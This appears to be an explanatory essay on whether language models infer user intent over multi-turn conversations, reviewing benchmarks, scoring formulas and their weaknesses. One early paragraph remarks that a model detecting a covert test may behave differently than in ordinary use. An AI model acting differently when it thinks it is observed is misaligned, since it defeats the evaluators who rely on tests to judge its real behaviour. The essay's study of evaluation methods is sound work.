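# Do large language models reliably infer a user's intent across a multi-turn conversation, and how would one test it?

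## What it means to infer a user's intent from a conversation

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude use one to write the assistant's side of a conversation. Users seldom spell out everything they want, so a good reply depends on inferring the user's intent, meaning what the user is trying to achieve with a message. Developers expect the assistant to do this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following" and calls for helpfulness that reflects care for people's deeper interests and intentions.

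The same words can carry different intents. Suppose a user ends a message with "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." If the user has just explained that they rarely show anyone what they make and are proud of this one, they want praise. If they have asked for bluntness because they would rather hear about the flaws before they publish, they want criticism. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, built this pair for an experiment on the inner workings of models and put the deciding remark at the start of the same message. In a longer conversation, the remark might come ten messages earlier. The closing words alone don't show which response the user wants, and a model that always suggests improvements will seem to have inferred the intent whenever the user wanted criticism.

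A model can combine what the user wrote earlier with the latest message, or it can go by what people who send such messages usually want. Both methods often lead to the same reply, which makes it hard to tell whether models infer intent across a multi-turn conversation (a turn is one message from either side).

### Requirements, motives and tests

The most obvious part of a user's intent is the set of instructions still in force, or active requirements. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates them with a purchase calculation. The user says early on that they are buying 4 bags, then later proposes 2 instead. The correct total is $300 if the user drops the idea and $150 if they go through with it. Both versions of the conversation mention both quantities, so the model has to track which one the user settled on. Any careful reader can check the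 answer from the transcript.

The transcript may not contain the user's motive, meaning the reason they are asking. Someone adding up the price of some bags could be placing an order, checking an invoice or helping a child with homework, and would need the same sum in each case. *IntPro* (2026), a paper on inferring intent with the help of a user's past behaviour, makes the general point that context constrains how to interpret a user's actions but may not settle which goal the user has. Often the best anyone could give is a well-judged estimate of how likely each motive is, and only the user can confirm which is right.

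The user may also be testing the model. The birdhouse may not exist, and the person describing it may be a researcher who wants to see what the model writes back. This motive deserves separate treatment because testers have reason to hide it, and because a model that detects a test may behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

Success at one of these inferences is weak evidence of success at the others. A model can keep track of the correct number of bags over twenty turns without any information about what the bags are for. It can also recognize a contrived exercise, in which the user keeps proposing and withdrawing changes for no visible reason, and still multiply by the wrong number.

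### What a user says and what a user means

The standard account in the philosophy of language of how hearers get from words to intentions comes from Paul Grice (1913–1988), who separated what a sentence means in general from what a speaker means by using it on a particular occasion. On his view, what a speaker means depends entirely on what the speaker intends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example of someone who asks "Could you close the door?" The words form a question, yet hearers close the door instead of answering "yes". Grice called what a hearer works out in this way a conversational implicature.

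In another of his examples, one person says they are low on petrol, and a second replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply doesn't entail that the station is open, but it would be irrelevant if the station were shut. The first person assumes that the second is trying to help, so they conclude that the station is probably open. The second person can cancel this implication without contradiction by adding that they don't know whether it is open. One reason to read a conversation as a whole is that a remark three turns later can cancel an implication that the earlier words still carry on their own.

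Grice's account fits some kinds of intent better than others. In its original form, a speaker means something only if she intends the hearer to recognise her intention, as when a driver flashes her headlights to tell an oncoming driver that his are off. The proud maker of the birdhouse similarly hopes that the reader will notice the pride. Someone checking an invoice may not care whether the assistant works out why, and a tester usually hopes that it won't. The account also assumes that the two parties share a goal and know that they share it, which a covert test undermines. Cooperative reasoning therefore does little to help a model infer a tester's purpose, and a model that flags a test is probably relying on something else, such as the test's resemblance to other tests.

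### How the earlier turns reach the model

A chat model receives the conversation's history, all the turns before the user's latest message, afresh each time rather than remembering it as a person would. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the interface to the company's models as "stateless", meaning that the programmer's software sends the full conversation with every request. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests in the same way, although both companies can also store a conversation and supply the earlier turns themselves. Software then turns the messages into one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), with markers to show who wrote what, and the model continues that sequence, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains.

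Anthropic points out that the assistant's earlier turns need not have come from the model. An experimenter can therefore write both sides of a conversation, then change one remark and leave everything else the same.

A model that has the conversation history may not use it well. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that accuracy and recall degrade as the text grows. The newest Claude models accept up to a million tokens, and as a conversation nears the limit, the service can replace its older parts with a summary. That summary might leave out a passing remark about being proud of a birdhouse.

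Messages also differ in how clearly they show that they depend on earlier turns. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) uses three kinds of dependence to build its test tasks. The latest message may leave out information that an earlier turn supplied, refer to something earlier by a pronoun or an ellipsis, or need information from more than two turns back. A request such as "book it for then" is obviously incomplete, which is a cue to look for the missing details. The birdhouse message is complete as it stands, so a model could answer it smoothly without drawing on anything earlier.

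Many current models write a reasoning trace before their final answer. OpenAI says the model uses the tokens in this trace to plan its response. Programmers using Anthropic's interface send these traces back with the earlier messages at each exchange, and the interface keeps them by default for newer models but strips them for older ones. Without its earlier traces, a model can't draw on its previous conclusion about what the user wants and has to work it out again from the messages.

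The experiments frequently use language models in two other roles. A simulated user is a program, usually another language model, that plays the user, often with a goal that the experimenter has set and the assistant cannot see. A model judge is a language model that scores another model's answers, for instance on whether a reply to the birdhouse message offers unwanted advice. Simulated users and model judges make it practical to run thousands of conversations, but they also introduce a second model's assumptions about what users typically want. A judge that shares the assistant's assumptions may mark a good guess as a correct inference.

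### Inference and execution

When a reply misses, the model may have misread the intent, or it may have read the intent correctly and done the work badly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, separate the two with a formula:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

Here C is the context, everything both sides have written up to and including the user's latest message. R is a response, I is a possible intent, and the sum Σ runs over all possible intents. P(R | C), on the left, is the probability of response R given that context. P(I | C) is the probability that the model in effect gives to intent I given the context, and Liu and colleagues call this part inference. P(R | I) is the probability that the model writes response R given intent I, and they call this part execution.

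Let R be a reply that congratulates the birdhouse's maker and gives no advice. Suppose the model assigns a 30% probability to the user wanting praise and 70% to the user wanting criticism, and that it writes R 90% of the time when it takes the intent to be praise and 5% of the time when it takes it to be criticism. The probability of R is then 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.305. A user who wanted praise therefore gets it about three times in ten, although the model would give it nine times in ten if it were certain of that intent.

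Probability theory alone yields a weaker version of the formula, with P(R | I, C) in place of P(R | I). To drop the C, Liu and colleagues assume that the rest of the context adds nothing once the intent is known. This strong assumption can hold only if I contains everything relevant in the conversation, and an intent such as "fix the bug" does not contain the code. The assumption also rules out distraction, where an abandoned draft makes the model's work worse even though the model has correctly identified it as abandoned. The formula also has no separate term for an intent that a model registers internally but fails to act on, which Kwon reports for some models with the birdhouse messages.

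The split is still useful because it suggests a control. An experimenter can state the whole intent in a single message and measure how often the model succeeds, to estimate execution. If the model succeeds less often when it has to gather the same intent from several turns, something about the conversation caused the drop, and to the extent that the assumption holds, the cause is a failure of inference.

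Liu and colleagues also think that users compress what they want into short, ambiguous messages, and that a model facing an uncertain context falls back on the intent that was most probable in its training, that of an "average user". They argue that scaling models up will not fix this, because the missing information is not in the conversation. That seems right for things the user never wrote, but it does not cover cases where the model fails to connect the latest message with a remark from ten turns earlier. Making that connection is contextual integration, which means combining information from earlier turns so that a different history leads to a suitably different inference.

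### Why a right answer is weak evidence

Assuming that a user has the most common intent is often correct, which makes test scores hard to interpret. Suppose that 70% of the users who send a certain message share one motive. A program that ignores the history and always names that motive scores 70%. A model that scores 74% has gained only 4 of the remaining 30 points, or about 13%. In general, if the program scores b and the model scores a, the model has gained (a − b) / (1 − b) of the possible improvement. In a test of 200 conversations, those 4 points amount to 8 conversations, and the standard error on a score of 74% is about 3 points.

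Even the 13% is a net figure. Suppose 700 of 1,000 users have the common motive and 300 have some other. One model might be right about all 700 and only 40 of the 300. Another might be right about 560 of the 700 and 180 of the 300. Both score 74%, but the first hardly ever departs from the usual guess, while the second draws heavily on the history and, as a result, misjudges 140 users with the common motive. Separate scores for common and uncommon motives would show this difference.

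A well-written explanation of the user's intent does not show that the model inferred it from the conversation either. A model could sensibly write "You're sharing this because you'd like feedback before you take it further" to many users who mention birdhouses. This is a plausible guess that fits typical users and would be much the same if the earlier conversation had been different. To detect such a guess, an experimenter needs a second conversation that begins differently but ends in the same message.

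### What "reliably" requires

An average score also doesn't show whether a model would get the same conversation right on a second attempt. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) follows fields such as aviation and nuclear power in treating reliability as having several dimensions. It measures four in AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools: consistency over repeated runs, robustness to changes such as rewording, predictability (whether the agent's confidence shows when it is likely to fail) and safety (limits on the harm that failures do).

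Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how consistent their outcomes are. One measure of this consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the success rate on a task over repeated runs. A model that is always right on 74 conversations out of 100 and always wrong on the other 26 scores 1. A model that is right 74% of the time on every conversation scores (0.48)², or about 0.23, and its users cannot count on any particular answer.

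A guesser that always names the most common motive would be perfectly consistent, because it gives the same answer on every run and under every rewording. But consistency is only desirable when the user's intent stays the same. If the conversation history changes the intent, the inference should change too.

To infer intent reliably, a model has to be right about users with unusual aims as well as typical ones, and stay right when users word the same thing differently, when the conversation is long, and when the same conversation is run again. Reliability also includes predictability, since a model that can tell when the conversation leaves the intent unclear can ask the user instead of guessing. The model also has to act on the inference in its reply. If it can correctly say, when asked, that the user who built the birdhouse wants congratulations, but it replies to that user with a list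 of improvements, the user is no better off than if the model had misread the message.

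## Tasks whose requirements arrive or change over several turns

Active requirements are the easiest part of intent to test, because a program can check the result. An experimenter takes a task with a known answer, spreads its details over a conversation, and sees whether the model still finds the answer. In the 2025 experiments, performance dropped sharply in every model tested. It still drops in the 2026 experiments, but the size of the drop varies widely between tests, and some of that variation seems to come from the tests themselves.

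### Instructions cut into pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards" that each carry one detail. In one example from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, Jay is making snowballs for a fight with his sister. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then mentions the sister, the 20 an hour, the target of 60 and the melting in separate messages.

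Jay loses 8 snowballs an hour to melting, so he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model given everything except the melting rate will calculate 3 hours. If it commits to that answer, it has to discard it when the user finally provides the melting rate.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on about 600 instructions, ten times each. The tasks were Python code, database queries, calls to software tools, word problems, table captions and summaries of documents. A simulated user (GPT-4o-mini) had all the pieces of each instruction and revealed at most one per message. It picked whichever fitted the conversation, so a model that asked a sensible question could get the relevant detail. Software scored every full answer, and the conversation ended when an answer was right or the pieces ran out.

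On average, the models scored 39% lower, in relative terms, when the instruction came in pieces over several turns than when it came whole. GPT-4o, for instance, fell from 93.8 to 67.9 on word problems. As a control, Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a bulleted list, and the models kept 95.1% of their original scores. Most of the loss therefore came from spreading the instructions over turns rather than from cutting them up and rewording them.

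Laban and colleagues divide the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. A model's aptitude on an instruction is the 90th percentile of its scores over the ten runs, and its unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%, and they conclude that the models mainly become less consistent rather than less able.

The two measures exaggerate this contrast. On four of the six tasks an answer scores either 0 or 100, so a model that succeeds in two to eight of its ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If its successes drop from ten runs to six, its aptitude stays at 100. Still, in good runs the models could solve much of what they had solved before, so the conversations must usually have contained the information they needed.

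The transcripts suggest that the bad runs happened because models answered too early, filled gaps with guesses, relied on their own earlier wrong answers, and gave the middle turns less weight than the first and last. Cutting an instruction into just two pieces caused a large drop in the two models that Laban and colleagues tried this on. Removing as much randomness as possible from both the model and the simulated user still left an unreliability of about 30 points.

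In another experiment, the user restated every piece in a final message and the model tried again. GPT-4o scored 76.6, up from 59.1 without the restatement, but it scored 90.9 when the same list opened a new conversation. The final message left nothing to infer, so something earlier in the transcript, most likely the model's own wrong attempts, was making its work worse. The formula for inference and execution assumes that this kind of distraction doesn't occur.

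In the final version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) describe the work as a controlled stress test and warn against reading it as a measurement of natural dialogue. They also note that the scoring favours the conversations that split the task across turns, because a model gets credit for its best answer on any turn. The models tested included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have long since replaced, so the 39% figure is now historical.

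Later work with the same method found a smaller loss on a different kind of task. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested systems that look up documents before replying, on questions whose answers combine several facts. Across ten models, scores fell by 11.7% when the lookup used all the user's messages and by 16.3% when it used only the latest one. Unreliability rose by 47%. Several of the models were old, so model progress probably doesn't explain the smaller loss. The type of task may explain it better. Laban and colleagues suspect that performance drops most when each new piece of information forces a model to rework a whole solution, and these questions have short factual answers.

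### Details that arrive, details that change, and new tasks

In the cut-up instructions, the user only adds information. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also lets the user change earlier details or move on to another task. For example, a user looking for a restaurant in New York might add that they are vegan, change the location to Brooklyn, or switch to booking a table, in which case the location and diet still apply.

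Tack and colleagues build each conversation backwards from an existing problem. They invent earlier values for the user to correct and earlier tasks for the user to leave behind, so that by the last message the user's request is the same as the original problem. The original answer key therefore still applies, and no model judge is needed. In the main test, each kind of change happens twice, for a total of six changes over seven turns. The table shows the percent accuracy of five of the nine models when the whole task is given in one message and after the six changes.

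| Model | GSM8K (word problems) | BIRD-SQL (database queries) | BrowseComp+ (research questions) | SWE-Bench Verified (software fixes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |

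The nine models performed most alike on the word problems. All of them solved more than 95% when the full problem came in one message, and between 73% and 83% after the changes. GPT 5.5 did no better than GPT 5.1, although it was ahead on the other three benchmarks.

The software results are harder to interpret. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 all scored zero after the changes, but Tack and colleagues report that several models, including GPT 5.1, used up their limit of 100 tool calls per turn. The models spent nearly all of these calls searching through the code, and fewer than 4 in 100 ran or edited anything. A model that runs out of calls before finishing a fix scores zero even if it has correctly inferred what the user wants, so these zeros are weak evidence about that ability. DeepSeek V3.2's unchanged 76% is also hard to interpret, because Tack and colleagues raised the limit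 to 200 calls per turn for it and Kimi K2.6 after both kept reaching the lower one. With only 50 software tasks, Gemini's fall from 86% to 84% is a difference of one task.

Tack and colleagues then tested each kind of change separately. On the word problems, GPT 5.5 scored 96.0% when the user only revealed details, 97.0% when the user only revised them, and 87.5% when the user only switched tasks. Switches are harder because the new request is often short, such as asking for a count instead of a list, and the model has to work out which earlier conditions still apply. Revealing details gradually had little effect on the word problems, but on the research questions it lowered GPT 5.5's score from 65% to 46%, which is below its score after all six changes. With 100 questions, some of that last difference is probably noise.

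Two further experiments help separate inference from execution. In one, at the end of each turn, GPT 5.1 had to state what the user currently wanted, and a model judge compared the statement with the known intent. When the user made two changes of the same kind, the statements were right 98% of the time for reveals, 96% for revisions and 82% for switches. GPT 5.1's final answers in the corresponding conversations were right 97%, 96.5% and 87% of the time. Both sets of figures follow a similar pattern, which suggests that on easy arithmetic most of the loss comes from misjudging what the user wants. But these are averages, so they don't show whether the wrong statements and the wrong answers came from the same conversations.

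In the other experiment, each user message restated the full current intent. GPT 5.5 scored 80% on database queries given in a single message, 65% after task switches, and 75% after task switches with the intent restated. This suggests that about two thirds of the loss came from failing to infer the intent and one third from trouble doing the work in a cluttered conversation. The split is rough because the sample was 100 questions.

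### Changes that the user proposes and then drops

The users in Tack and colleagues' study always go through with their revisions. Chen and colleagues added users who suggest a change and then decide against it. Their benchmark, Intent-Eval, takes 414 of the tasks that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces and turns each into four versions of one conversation. In the purchase calculation, the user asks how much a chef spent on onions and then says that the chef bought 4 bags. The versions differ in what happens next, but all end with the user supplying the remaining details, that each bag weighs 50 pounds and that onions cost $1.50 a pound.

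| Version | What the user does after mentioning 4 bags | Right answer | Average accuracy, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Goes straight on to the weight and price | 4 × 50 × $1.50 = $300 | 55.4% |
| Neutral | Asks two questions about the number of bags | $300 | 51.0% |
| Revised | Suggests 2 bags, then accepts the change | 2 × 50 × $1.50 = $150 | 49.9% |
| Retained | Suggests 2 bags, then drops the idea | $300 | 47.4% |

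These are averages over eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. The same models averaged 91.7% when they received the whole original task in one message.

Spreading the task over turns therefore lowered accuracy by 36 points. Adding two questions that changed nothing lowered it by another 4.4. A rejected proposal lowered accuracy by 8.1 points compared with the Original version, so more than half of its effect could come from the longer conversation alone. Rejected proposals also lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2% when everything was in one message, so that part of the problem doesn't depend on the number of turns.

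Models varied widely around this average. Across the four kinds of task combined, Claude Sonnet 5 lost about 3 points when the user proposed a change and then withdrew it, GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 9, and the small open model Qwen3-8B lost almost 19. Repetition makes the loss larger, at least for weaker models. In four open models, most of them small, accuracy fell from 47.6% to 26.8% after four rejected proposals in a row, but only to 39.5% after four rounds of neutral questions.

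Across ten models, Chen and colleagues found 748 cases in which a model solved the Original version of a task but failed the Retained version. In 446 of them (60%), the response contained the rejected content. In one case, Jairus earns $0.80 per task, Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus and then turned the idea down. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and reported a difference of $8 instead of $6. When the user instead accepted a change, only 31% of the new failures contained the old requirement.

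Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models treat whatever the user has mentioned as still in force. The worked examples show that this happens, but the 60% may overstate how often, because the automatic check covered explanations and code comments as well as the answer itself. It would also count a reply that mentioned the dropped figure only to set it aside, then made some other mistake.

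### Scores that look too much alike

The database results in Intent-Eval are suspicious. In the Original version, five of the eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and the much smaller open model Gemma-4-26B, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks (42% or 43%). All five solved more than 92% of these tasks when they came in one message. Models from different developers are unlikely to misread users at almost exactly the same rate. It seems more likely that about 60 of the conversations have something in common that makes nearly any model fail.

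Several features of the test could lower a model's score. The simulated user gives brief, casual paraphrases, which may omit a detail such as which columns to return. The scorer runs each query and requires its results to match the reference, so a reasonable query can fail because of a small ambiguity. Only the final response counts, so a model that has already written a good query gets no credit if it answers the user's last remark with a comment or a fragment.

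Some evidence suggests that the test is not faulty. Chen and colleagues inspected 2,317 messages in which the simulated user revealed a detail and judged that 98.6% of them conveyed it properly. Models can also score above 42%, since Gemma-4-26B reached 64.5% on the same tasks after extra training. But that training might have taught the model to follow the conversation better, or to finish with the kind of answer that the scorer accepts. Comparing which tasks the five models failed, and reading the conversations they all failed, would do much to show whether the test is at fault.

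The tool-call tasks raise a similar doubt. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the eight models overall, scored highest across turns at 56%, compared with 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 41% for GPT-5.6 Luna. It's hard to believe that the oldest and smallest models understand users best, so something else about the replies is probably affecting the scores.

The two 2026 benchmarks also give different estimates of how much scores fall when details are revealed gradually. On GSM8K, which both use, GPT 5.5 lost 3 points in Tack and colleagues' version, while in Intent-Eval GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 95% to 77% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 95% to 65%. Tack and colleagues wrote the user's messages from templates that keep every figure intact, and they spread the details over three turns. Chen and colleagues used a simulated user instructed to be lazy and brief, often over more turns, and they capped each reply at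 4,096 tokens, including any reasoning. They also compared these scores with scores on the original wording, without a control that listed the pieces in one message, so their 36-point drop includes any effect of the rewording. Running one model through both set-ups would show how much these choices matter.

Coding is the exception in Intent-Eval. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 96% to 93% and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%. Current models can evidently collect requirements over several turns with little loss in at least one domain, perhaps because developers have trained them heavily on long programming sessions.

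### Requests that leave out what the user already said

*Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* bases its benchmark, WildToolBench, on patterns in real users' logs, whereas the benchmarks discussed so far split up complete instructions. WildToolBench has 256 conversations with four tasks each, and human annotators checked the tool calls that serve as correct answers. The later requests omit some of the information the model needs, which appears in earlier turns, sometimes more than two turns back.

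None of the 57 models got all four tasks right in more than 15% of conversations, but a low figure is expected when all four must succeed. The best model solved 61% of individual tasks, and at that rate four independent tasks would all succeed about 14% of the time (0.61⁴ ≈ 0.14). The individual scores are more informative. No model reached 50% on requests that depended on distant turns, and accuracy fell steadily during a conversation. Gemini 2.0 Thinking solved 78% of first tasks and 50% of fourth tasks, and GPT-5 fell from 62% to 39%.

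Hidden information may explain much of that decline, but the benchmark has no matching version in which the user gives all the information. Tool use also accounts for some of the difficulty, since no model solved more than 44% of the tasks that needed several tool calls. Most of the leading models in the comparison date from 2025.

In a quarter of the tasks, the user never gave enough information, and the correct response was to ask for it. The best model asked 52% of the time, and GPT-5 asked 32% of the time. Models often called a tool instead, so they had to guess the missing detail or do without it.

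### Whether the information is missing or unused

Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to missing information and a tendency to fall back on the "average user". They propose using a model called the Mediator to rewrite the conversation as one complete request. The assistant receives only this request. The Mediator follows a short list of rules, which another model writes by comparing failed conversations with full instructions for the same tasks, using five examples of each kind of task.

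They tested this on four of Laban and colleagues' tasks. The table gives average scores.

| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

Rewriting recovered between half and two thirds of the loss. Liu and colleagues also tried two other methods with GPT-4o-mini, but neither helped much. The model scored 54.7 with a summary of the conversation and 56.5 with a memory system that retrieves facts from earlier turns.

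These results fit poorly with Liu and colleagues' explanation. If the conversation lacked critical details, a rewriter reading the same conversation could restore them only by knowing the user's habits. But the example rules they publish aren't specific to any user. Under these rules, the Mediator gathers the figures the user gave, ignores the assistant's replies, and leaves out conversational filler. Liu and colleagues themselves write that the model "usually has access to the raw information" but fails to work out how the user means to apply it.

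By the last turn, the user has disclosed every piece of the instruction. Models that receive those pieces as a list score almost as well as they do with the original instruction, so the pieces contain enough information. In the snowball problem, Liu and colleagues' account can explain an early answer of 3 hours, but not why a model would keep that answer after the user has said that the snowballs melt.

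Their claim that scaling cannot help rests on this account and on the finding that small and large models lost a similar share of their scores in the 2025 data. The newer coding results don't fit that pattern. They show that the loss from multi-turn conversation is not fixed, though the improvement could come from better training rather than larger size.

Training experiments provide more direct evidence. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) used self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself. The teacher copy sees all the pieces of a task in one message, while the student copy sees them spread over a conversation and learns to give the teacher's final answer. Before this stage, the student practises holding back its answer or asking for details until it has what it needs. After training, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92–100% of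 their single-message scores on word problems. They received no extra information about the user, so the conversations must already have contained enough.

Another remedy, *MAIGO* (2026), also uses self-distillation, with supervision from cleaned-up conversation histories. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) instead rewards models for correct answers and for abstaining.

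Chen and colleagues, the developers of Intent-Eval, adapted self-distillation to users who change their minds. Their teacher sees whichever version of the task is in force after the user's decision: 4 bags if the user dropped the idea of 2, and 2 bags if the user accepted it. The student reads the full conversation and writes an answer. Training then minimises the average distance between the two copies' predictions at each token of that answer:

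L = (1/n) Σ JS(pₜ(student), pₜ(teacher))

Here n is the number of tokens in the answer, and pₜ is the set of probabilities each copy assigns to possible next tokens at position t. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they differ more.

This training raised the average accuracy of four open models across the four versions from 40.3% to 51.1%, compared with 47.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers. Accuracy improved most on tool calls, by 21.5 points. The advantage over fine-tuning was large when the user accepted a change (50.9% against 43.0%). It disappeared when the user rejected one (38.6% against 39.1%), so the trained models are still poor at disregarding rejected changes.

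Success on these benchmarks may not carry over to real conversations. In both experiments, the training conversations were built the same way as the test conversations, so a model could learn that this kind of user always has one more detail to give. That alone would stop it from answering too early in the test, but the delay would annoy a real user who had already said everything.

### What a correct answer shows about intent

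These tests have a clear advantage over asking a model what the user wants, because a plausible guess rarely passes them. For example, there is no usual number of bags for a chef to buy, so a program that ignores the earlier turns can't calculate the bill.

The Revised and Retained versions of each Intent-Eval task differ only in the user's decision but have different right answers, so they come close to isolating the use of conversation history. However, a model could average 50% across the two versions by always using the latest figure mentioned, which would get every Revised task right and every Retained task wrong. The eight models actually averaged about 49%. Counting only the tasks that a model gets right in both versions would give this strategy no credit. Some separate scores are already high enough to rule it out. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 93% of the Revised coding tasks and 85% of the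 Retained ones, so it must have solved at least 78% in both versions.

A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have misread a requirement, made an arithmetic error, used up its tool budget or answered in the wrong format. Single-message controls measure how often a model fails at the task itself, but not how much an untidy transcript interferes with the work. Tack and colleagues' method of restating the current intent inside the conversation comes closest to separating the two, and has so far produced a rough estimate for one model on one benchmark.

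All of these tests concern active requirements, and a model can get full marks without inferring why the user is asking. To score how well a model infers a user's motives, someone has to know those motives independently of the task, either because an experimenter assigned a goal to a simulated user or because a real user wrote down why they were asking.

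## Simulated users with goals the model cannot see

An experimenter who invents a user knows what that user wants. The simulated user follows a description, hidden from the tested model, of who they are, what they are trying to achieve and what limits they face. The model has to discover these things by asking questions or picking up on cues.

The model can learn about the goal only from the simulated user, which may reveal it unprompted or withhold it in ways that no person would. A model can therefore score well because it had a helpful user or made a lucky guess.

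### One opening message from two different people

*InfoQuest* (de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of 500 vague opening messages with two people who could have sent it. In one message, the user wants to "connect with more people who understand what I'm going through". The sender could be a social media influencer who wants to reach people interested in mental health, or an international student who wants friends but has little money or free time and struggles with the language.

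Gemini 2.0 Flash plays the user for up to ten turns. A small judge model checks the assistant's replies against five yes-or-no criteria written for that user, such as whether the assistant offered solutions that fit a small budget. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, meeting 4.39 criteria in 8.0 turns on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 3.63, fewer than the 4.03 met by Falcon3-7B, a small open model. The most common failure was giving a long list of generic advice instead of asking about the user's situation.

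Models could score well without asking many questions. In a transcript that de Oliveira and colleagues reproduce, the assistant answers the simulated influencer with eight numbered lists in a row and no real questions. The influencer still reveals, one remark at a time, that they already post on several platforms, are short of time and want to stay true to themselves. The simulator does this because its instructions include the five checklist questions and a direction to steer the assistant towards the next one when it gets stuck. Picking up on such hints is a kind of inference, but real users don't base their hints on a checklist.

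A long list of advice can also satisfy several checklist items just by covering many possibilities. One could measure this by scoring each conversation against the checklist for the other person who might have sent the same opening message. If advice to the influencer also satisfied three of the student's five items, much of the score would reflect plausible guessing. The conversation logs are public, so anyone could run this comparison.

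Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) took 250 complete requests that real people had sent to a commercial assistant and removed information in two steps. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points became a request to "work on" the article in five bullet points, then a request for help with the article. When given the versions with the least information, GPT-5.4 asked a question 10.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.6%.

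It is sometimes reasonable for a model to answer without asking a clarifying question. Someone who asks for five bullet points on an article, for example, almost certainly wants a summary. Zhang and colleagues also scored how well each answer covered the user's original requirements, with a penalty for unsupported assumptions. The open model Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.58 on complete requests and 0.38 on those with the least detail, even though it asked a clarifying question on only 2% of the least detailed ones. With plausible guesses and whatever details remained in the message, it reached about two thirds of its score on complete requests.

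This model asked questions much more often when the prompt encouraged them, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that it could already seek missing information. The question rates in the table suggest a less favourable reading.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Complete request | Aim unclear | Aim unclear, details missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| With a prompt encouraging questions | 42.8% | 38.4% | 47.2% |
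| After training on simulated conversations | 5.2% | 88.4% | 91.2% |

With the prompt, the model asked questions almost as often when nothing was missing from the request as when something was, so the prompt made it ask more often without making it much better at detecting missing information. Training taught it to distinguish complete requests from incomplete ones, at least on requests like those it had trained on. On a separate set of ambiguous questions, the trained model asked for clarification on only 16.3%, up from 1.1%.

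### Preferences that come out only when the model asks

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) used simulated users that only answer questions. Its simplest task is 20 Questions. GPT-4o plays the user and has an object hidden from the tested model. The tested model asks yes-or-no questions, guesses after each answer, and wins if it names the object within 20 turns.

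The four tested models, all small and now dated, won between 62% and 95% of games when they knew the category. When they didn't, Claude 3.5 Haiku's success rate with fruit fell from 90% to 7%, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 93% to 20%. GPT-4o-mini still identified 97% of animals, partly because it tended to ask early whether the object was alive. These results show how well a model plans a search but little about how well it reads cues, because the hidden object doesn't affect how the user writes.

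The other two tasks are closer to ordinary use. In one, the user asks a question, such as where to eat in Mumbai, and has up to three hidden preferences, such as avoiding spicy food. In the other, the user wants a summary that suits their tastes. The model can ask one question per turn for up to ten turns. It writes a full answer after each turn and succeeds as soon as a model judge rates the answer as satisfying every preference. With three preferences, success rates ranged from 87% to 93% on medical questions but only 17% to 50% on shopping questions.

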